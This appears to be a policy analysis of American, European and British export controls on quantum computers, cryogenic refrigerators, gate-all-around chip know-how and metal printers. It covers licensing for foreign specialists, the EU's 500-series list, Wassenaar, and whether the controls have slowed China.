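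BIS justified this by citing a worldwide shortage of quantum computing experts, which universities and companies had described as one of the largest obstacles to faster progress. More than half of the degrees in quantum information science and related fields at American institutions went to temporary US residents. BIS added that companies abroad were becoming more attractive to specialists, partly because of rising investment and partly because of uncertainty about American immigration policy. It concluded that requiring licenses for people from D:1 and D:5 countries would be "devastating" to future progress because the field depends on these people.

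The evidence supports a general need for foreign talent better than it supports this conclusion. The figure on degrees covers temporary residents from every country, but the license requirement would have affected only those from D:1 and D:5 countries. BIS did not say how many quantum specialists come from those countries or estimate how much sensitive knowledge might leave with them, so its judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks is hard to check.

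As a safeguard, BIS requires employers and universities that use the general license to report each year on the people who receive the technology, including the personal information a license application would require. When such a person leaves, the institution has 30 days to tell BIS. It must also say, if it knows, whether the person is going to work in a D:1 or D:5 country or moving to another employer or university in the United States. If BIS finds someone's access inconsistent with national security, it can require a license for that access to continue.

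These reports can alert BIS to a problem, but often only after the person has learned the technology. A physicist who joins a company in January may first appear in a report due the following February. BIS still gets information it would lack under a complete exemption. Employers don't have to wait for permission before someone starts work, but they have to gather much of the information they would need to request it, which helps explain the consultant Carl Williams's concern about the burden on small companies.

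For chips, BIS similarly argued that American companies have trouble hiring and keeping specialists in gate-all-around technology, and that they already have strong commercial reasons to protect their secrets by vetting employees and limiting access. That reasoning would also apply to new employees, but BIS gave a general license only for people already employed. For metal printers, BIS said it lacked comparable workforce information, so it kept the license requirement for new staff from D:1 and D:5 countries.

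### The request for comments and later changes

BIS presented its treatment of quantum specialists as open to change. It invited comments until November 5, 2024, under docket number BIS-2024-0020, and asked what would happen if it withdrew the quantum general license. It asked how many people would need licenses, what share of the workforce they made up, and whether many came from particular countries. It also asked whether companies would move research or manufacturing elsewhere, and whether the controls would affect basic research intended for publication.

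The answers could supply the main figure missing from BIS's argument, the number of specialists from D:1 and D:5 countries. BIS said it would use them to consider "future imposition of deemed export requirements", so a company that builds a research team around the general license risks having BIS withdraw the license later. BIS also asked for comments on the clarity of the new entries and on the IEC framework, especially its effects on supply chains and compliance.

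On December 27, 2024, BIS corrected errors in the rule without changing its policy. It replaced references to General Order No. 4 with references to No. 6 and fixed a wrong cross-reference in the metal printer entry. It also clarified that the exclusion for people from outside D:1 and D:5 covers both quantum software under 4D906 and quantum technology under 4E906. It added a missing anti-terrorism control to 3C908, one of the entries for purified silicon and germanium, but this made little practical difference because the item already needed a license for every destination.

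The main provisions were still in place in BIS's text of January 17, 2026. The national security section had the same worldwide license requirement and the same review policy for each country group, and it kept September 6, 2024 as the cutoff for existing employees.

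## Have other countries followed, and have the controls worked?

The number of countries with matching controls has more than doubled since December 2024, mainly because the European Union put the items on its common list. It is much harder to tell whether the controls have slowed China, which was already under other restrictions.

### One EU list in place of several national ones

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* took effect on November 15, 2025. It replaced the EU's entire list of dual-use items and introduced the 500 series, which covers items that member states agreed to control even though the multilateral regimes had not listed them. It applies directly in all 27 member states.

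Before that, at least seven member states had their own lists: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. These lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells. Because goods move freely within the EU, a French control achieved little if a buyer could get the same refrigerator through a member state that did not control it. Governments could enforce another member state's list under Article 10, but they did not have to.

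The legal basis for the 500 series is open to question. Article 17(1)(a) of the EU dual-use regulation lets the Commission change the list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the export control regimes, but not add an item just because it considers the item dangerous. For the 500 series, the Commission relied on a May 23, 2025 notice from the member states, which had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission thus treated commitments by individual Wassenaar members as sufficient, even though Wassenaar itself had not agreed to the controls.

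That reading is defensible, because the article refers to what states have accepted and does not mention a decision by a regime. But it fits Cyprus poorly, since Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object before the Commission published the regulation, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

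The change also made some exports easier. A general authorization called EU001 lets companies send most items on the common list to a few close partners, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Switzerland, without individual licenses. EU001 does not cover items that appear only on a national list, so it began to cover quantum computers when the Commission moved them to the common list.

Governments still have to remove national controls that overlap with the EU list. The Netherlands published its changes on November 24, 2025, and backdated them to November 15.

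On September 14, 2026, the Commission announced another update that combined changes agreed in the regimes with extra commitments by member states. It adds equipment for making and inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks, machines that clean wafers one at a time, and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Parliament and the Council again had two months to examine it, so it could not take effect before mid-November unless they finished early.

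### Britain adopts the European numbers

Britain had put its controls in three national entries, PL9013 to PL9015. Strong & Herd's *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls* traces these entries to a government notice of March 12, 2024. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) announced that new regulations would move the controls into a British 500 series on December 16, 2025. The Isle of Man Government's *Amendments to Export Control legislation* (2025) confirms that the changes took effect in the Isle of Man that day.

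The main purpose was to align Great Britain with Northern Ireland, where the EU list applies directly. For a month, the same quantum computer had been 4A506 in Belfast and PL9014 in London. The British and EU numbers now match, and most American ones differ only by having a 9 in place of the 5:

| Item | United States | EU and Britain | Britain until December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 4A906 | 4A506 | PL9014.a.1 |
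| Powerful refrigerators | 3A904 | 3A504 | PL9013.a.6 |
| Gate-all-around technology | 3E905 | 3E505 | PL9013.d.2 |
| Software for copying chips | 3D907 | 3D507 | PL9013.c.3 |
| Metal printers | 2B910 | 2B510 | PL9015.a.1 |

EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, which reprints a law firm's summary, calls the 500 series "EU-only controls". The numbers came from the EU, but many of the controls also exist in the United States, Canada, Japan and elsewhere.

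The British and EU lists also go beyond the American rule of September 2024. Entry 4A507, for example, covers computers that contain certain advanced chips, which the United States controls under separate rules. The December 2025 regulations added six entries to the British list, including lithography equipment and special metal powders.

Britain planned to introduce further controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialized materials in early December 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). The notice attributed some of the changes to the regimes' 2025 reviews and others to Britain's "wider international commitments".

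The European updates also matter to companies outside the EU. The day after the Commission's September 2026 announcement, the Swiss consultant Bollhalder published *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (2026), which sets out what Swiss exporters should check.

### How closely do the texts match?

Entry 4A506 in the EU list is almost a copy of 4A906 in the Federal Register (2024). Both use the same eight tiers, exclude annealing machines, and give the same explanation of how to treat light-based computers. The US and EU lists should therefore agree on whether a complete quantum computer is controlled.

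The American and EU entries could treat the same part differently. Both cover components "specially designed" for a controlled computer, but American regulations define that term and the EU regulation does not. Under the American definition, a part is generally not controlled if an equivalent part is used in an uncontrolled product that is already in production. If a company sells the same control unit for an uncontrolled 20-qubit computer and a controlled 150-qubit one, the unit could fall outside the American control, while a European authority might still require a license.

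The rules on know-how differ more. The American quantum controls cover know-how for developing and producing parts. The EU's general entry on computer technology, 4E001.a, covers know-how for developing, producing or using any equipment in section 4A, which now includes quantum computers. Read literally, it could apply to detailed know-how for repairing a quantum computer. The Commission may not have intended this, because a separate paragraph, 4E001.b.3, covers know-how for quantum parts and would be redundant if 4E001.a already covered that know-how.

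The notes to the EU's gate-all-around entry, 3E505, also lack the American exclusions for chip layouts and 3D NAND memory. A memory maker or chip designer in Europe might therefore need to ask its licensing authority about work that is clearly exempt in the United States.

A country can still qualify for License Exception IEC despite these differences, but an item exempt under one list might not be exempt under the other.

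### Has Wassenaar listed any of the items?

Wassenaar has continued to update its lists. The EU's 2025 update included changes that Wassenaar members agreed to in 2024, but the EU still had to use its 500 series to control quantum computers, gate-all-around know-how and metal printers.

At the Wassenaar Arrangement's plenary of December 3–4, 2025, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems because they no longer considered them militarily significant. The statement gives only examples, none of which is an item from the American rule. The ceramic composites come closest, but the American entry covers know-how for their protective coatings.

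There is no sign that Wassenaar has listed any of the plurilateral items. It does control one closely related product, software for designing gate-all-around chips, which members agreed to list in December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026.

At least 32 of the 42 Wassenaar members now control quantum computers on nearly the same terms. They are the 26 members in the EU, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and the United States. The remaining members include Russia, India, South Korea, Switzerland and Türkiye, and some of them may have adopted controls of their own. Taiwan and Singapore are not Wassenaar members.

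### Have the controls slowed China?

License records would be the most direct evidence, but even complete records would be hard to interpret. Many companies probably never apply because applications for China face a presumption of denial, so a low number of refusals could mean either that demand was low or that the rule had deterred most sellers. BIS also receives annual reports on foreign quantum specialists, a requirement still in force in June 2026 according to the eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*. Those reports cover employees' access to technology and provide little information about sales to China.

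Trade in dilution refrigerators, which cool many quantum processors, should be a better indicator. Two leading makers, Bluefors and Oxford Instruments, are based in Finland and Britain. Since September 2024, the Finnish, British and American governments have all been able to block sales of powerful models to China.

The effect is hard to see in customs statistics because the international codes group these refrigerators with other refrigerating equipment. Buyers may also have stocked up before the controls began. A good test would compare Chinese purchases of refrigerators just above and just below the controlled cooling power. The controls would be the likely cause if sales fell only above the limit, but a fall in both types might reflect weaker demand or a switch to Chinese suppliers.

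Chinese quantum processors have continued to improve despite the controls. In December 2024, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China presented Zuchongzhi 3.0, a 105-qubit processor with an average two-qubit error of about 3.8 × 10⁻³. Zuchongzhi 3.2 followed a year later, with an advance in error correction.

However, these results don't show that the controls had no effect. The team presented Zuchongzhi 3.0 three months after the American rule, too soon for the rule to have had much influence on its design. A laboratory can also use one refrigerator for several generations of processors, so a ban on new purchases may take years to have an effect. Nobody knows what the Chinese team would have achieved with free access to Western equipment.

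BIS had already put the university on its Entity List in May 2024, so American suppliers needed a license to send it anything covered by the EAR. For that laboratory, the main change in September 2024 was that more partner countries were controlling exports of their own equipment.

The effect on advanced chips is even harder to isolate. The United States had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and the Dutch government had kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019. If Chinese companies struggle to make gate-all-around chips, those earlier measures are at least as likely to be the cause as the 2024 control on know-how.

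The evidence so far shows that the controls have reduced the number of countries from which China can freely buy the items, but not how much this has slowed China's quantum or chip programs.

### Does bypassing consensus weaken Wassenaar?

If governments can adopt a control without Russia, they have less reason to negotiate a text that every Wassenaar member can accept. Members outside the smaller group, such as India and South Africa, may also be less willing to enforce rules they had no part in writing. Over time, Wassenaar could end up only maintaining old entries while a group of American partners decides which new technologies to control.

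This does not seem to have happened yet. At the plenaries since 2024, members revised entries on military technology and dropped outdated ones, with Russia still taking part. Waiting for consensus would also have kept quantum computers off the EU list for as long as one member objected. But the two rounds of European additions show that governments no longer treat acting outside Wassenaar as a one-time exception, and the concern about Wassenaar grows stronger as they do it more often.

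### Do matching controls still cost companies too much?

The EU list removed much of the confusion that national lists had caused, but national authorities still decide on licenses, so a Finnish refrigerator maker and a French one apply to different offices. Britain's rules will also diverge slightly, because Britain plans to revoke its version of EU001 in Great Britain, where a newer British license has superseded it. The EU version will continue to apply in Northern Ireland.

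*Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) asked for faster licensing and for EU001 to cover South Korea. It is odd that EU001 covers Switzerland and New Zealand but not South Korea, which is a Wassenaar member and a major technology partner.

The case for faster licensing is harder to assess because, as Ivezic points out, QuIC's paper has no data on how long licenses take. A two-week delay would be a nuisance for a company selling large refrigerators, but a six-month delay could lose it the order. Without figures for each country, it is also impossible to tell whether the problem is the EU rules or a few slow national offices.

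EU001 lets companies export nearly everything on the EU's control list to chosen partner countries without individual licences, even if those countries don't control the same items. BIS's License Exception IEC covers an item only if the partner country also controls it. The EU's approach is much easier for companies, but it gives partner governments no reason to adopt missing controls.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

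When Western companies cannot sell to China, Chinese makers of refrigerators, amplifiers and control electronics gain customers they might otherwise have lost to better foreign products. The revenue and experience help them improve their own products. In the long run, Western companies could lose the Chinese market and their technical lead, and their governments would have less influence over what China can build.

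China was pursuing self-reliance well before these controls. In 2021, the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that its own dilution refrigerator had reached about 0.01 kelvin, cold enough for superconducting qubits. A Chinese refrigerator that appeared in 2025 or 2026 may therefore have come from a program that began years earlier.

The controls can still be worthwhile if they delay China for long enough. Chinese developers may lose time while domestic suppliers turn working prototypes into reliable products that laboratories can buy in large numbers. The case for the controls is weakest for equipment that China can already nearly match, because the delay is short and the lost sales are permanent. It is stronger for gate-all-around manufacturing, which depends on many kinds of tools and know-how.

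### How do later American controls compare?

In December 2024, BIS extended American licensing to some chipmaking tools made abroad and destined for China. It exempted exports from a list of partner countries that included Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. As with License Exception IEC, a partner could avoid American licensing by imposing its own controls. The pressure to do so was greater, though, because BIS was now claiming authority over foreign companies' sales to China.

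The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 departed further from the IEC model. It gave a small number of close allies the easiest access to advanced AI chips and limited the quantity available to most other countries. A country could not gain full access just by adopting a matching control on the chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Chipmaking tools are still where American policy depends most on partners, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the best ones. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally those partners to keep militarily important equipment from China. The 2024 rule offers one way to do so, but its main reward, license-free access to American goods, may not persuade a government whose companies would lose large sales to China.

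The IEC model is less suited to the problem behind the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips. A customer in one country can rent computing power from a data center in another, and no chip crosses a border when they do. Two governments could have identical controls on shipping the chips and still differ on who may use them remotely, so partners would also have to match their rules on computing services and customers.
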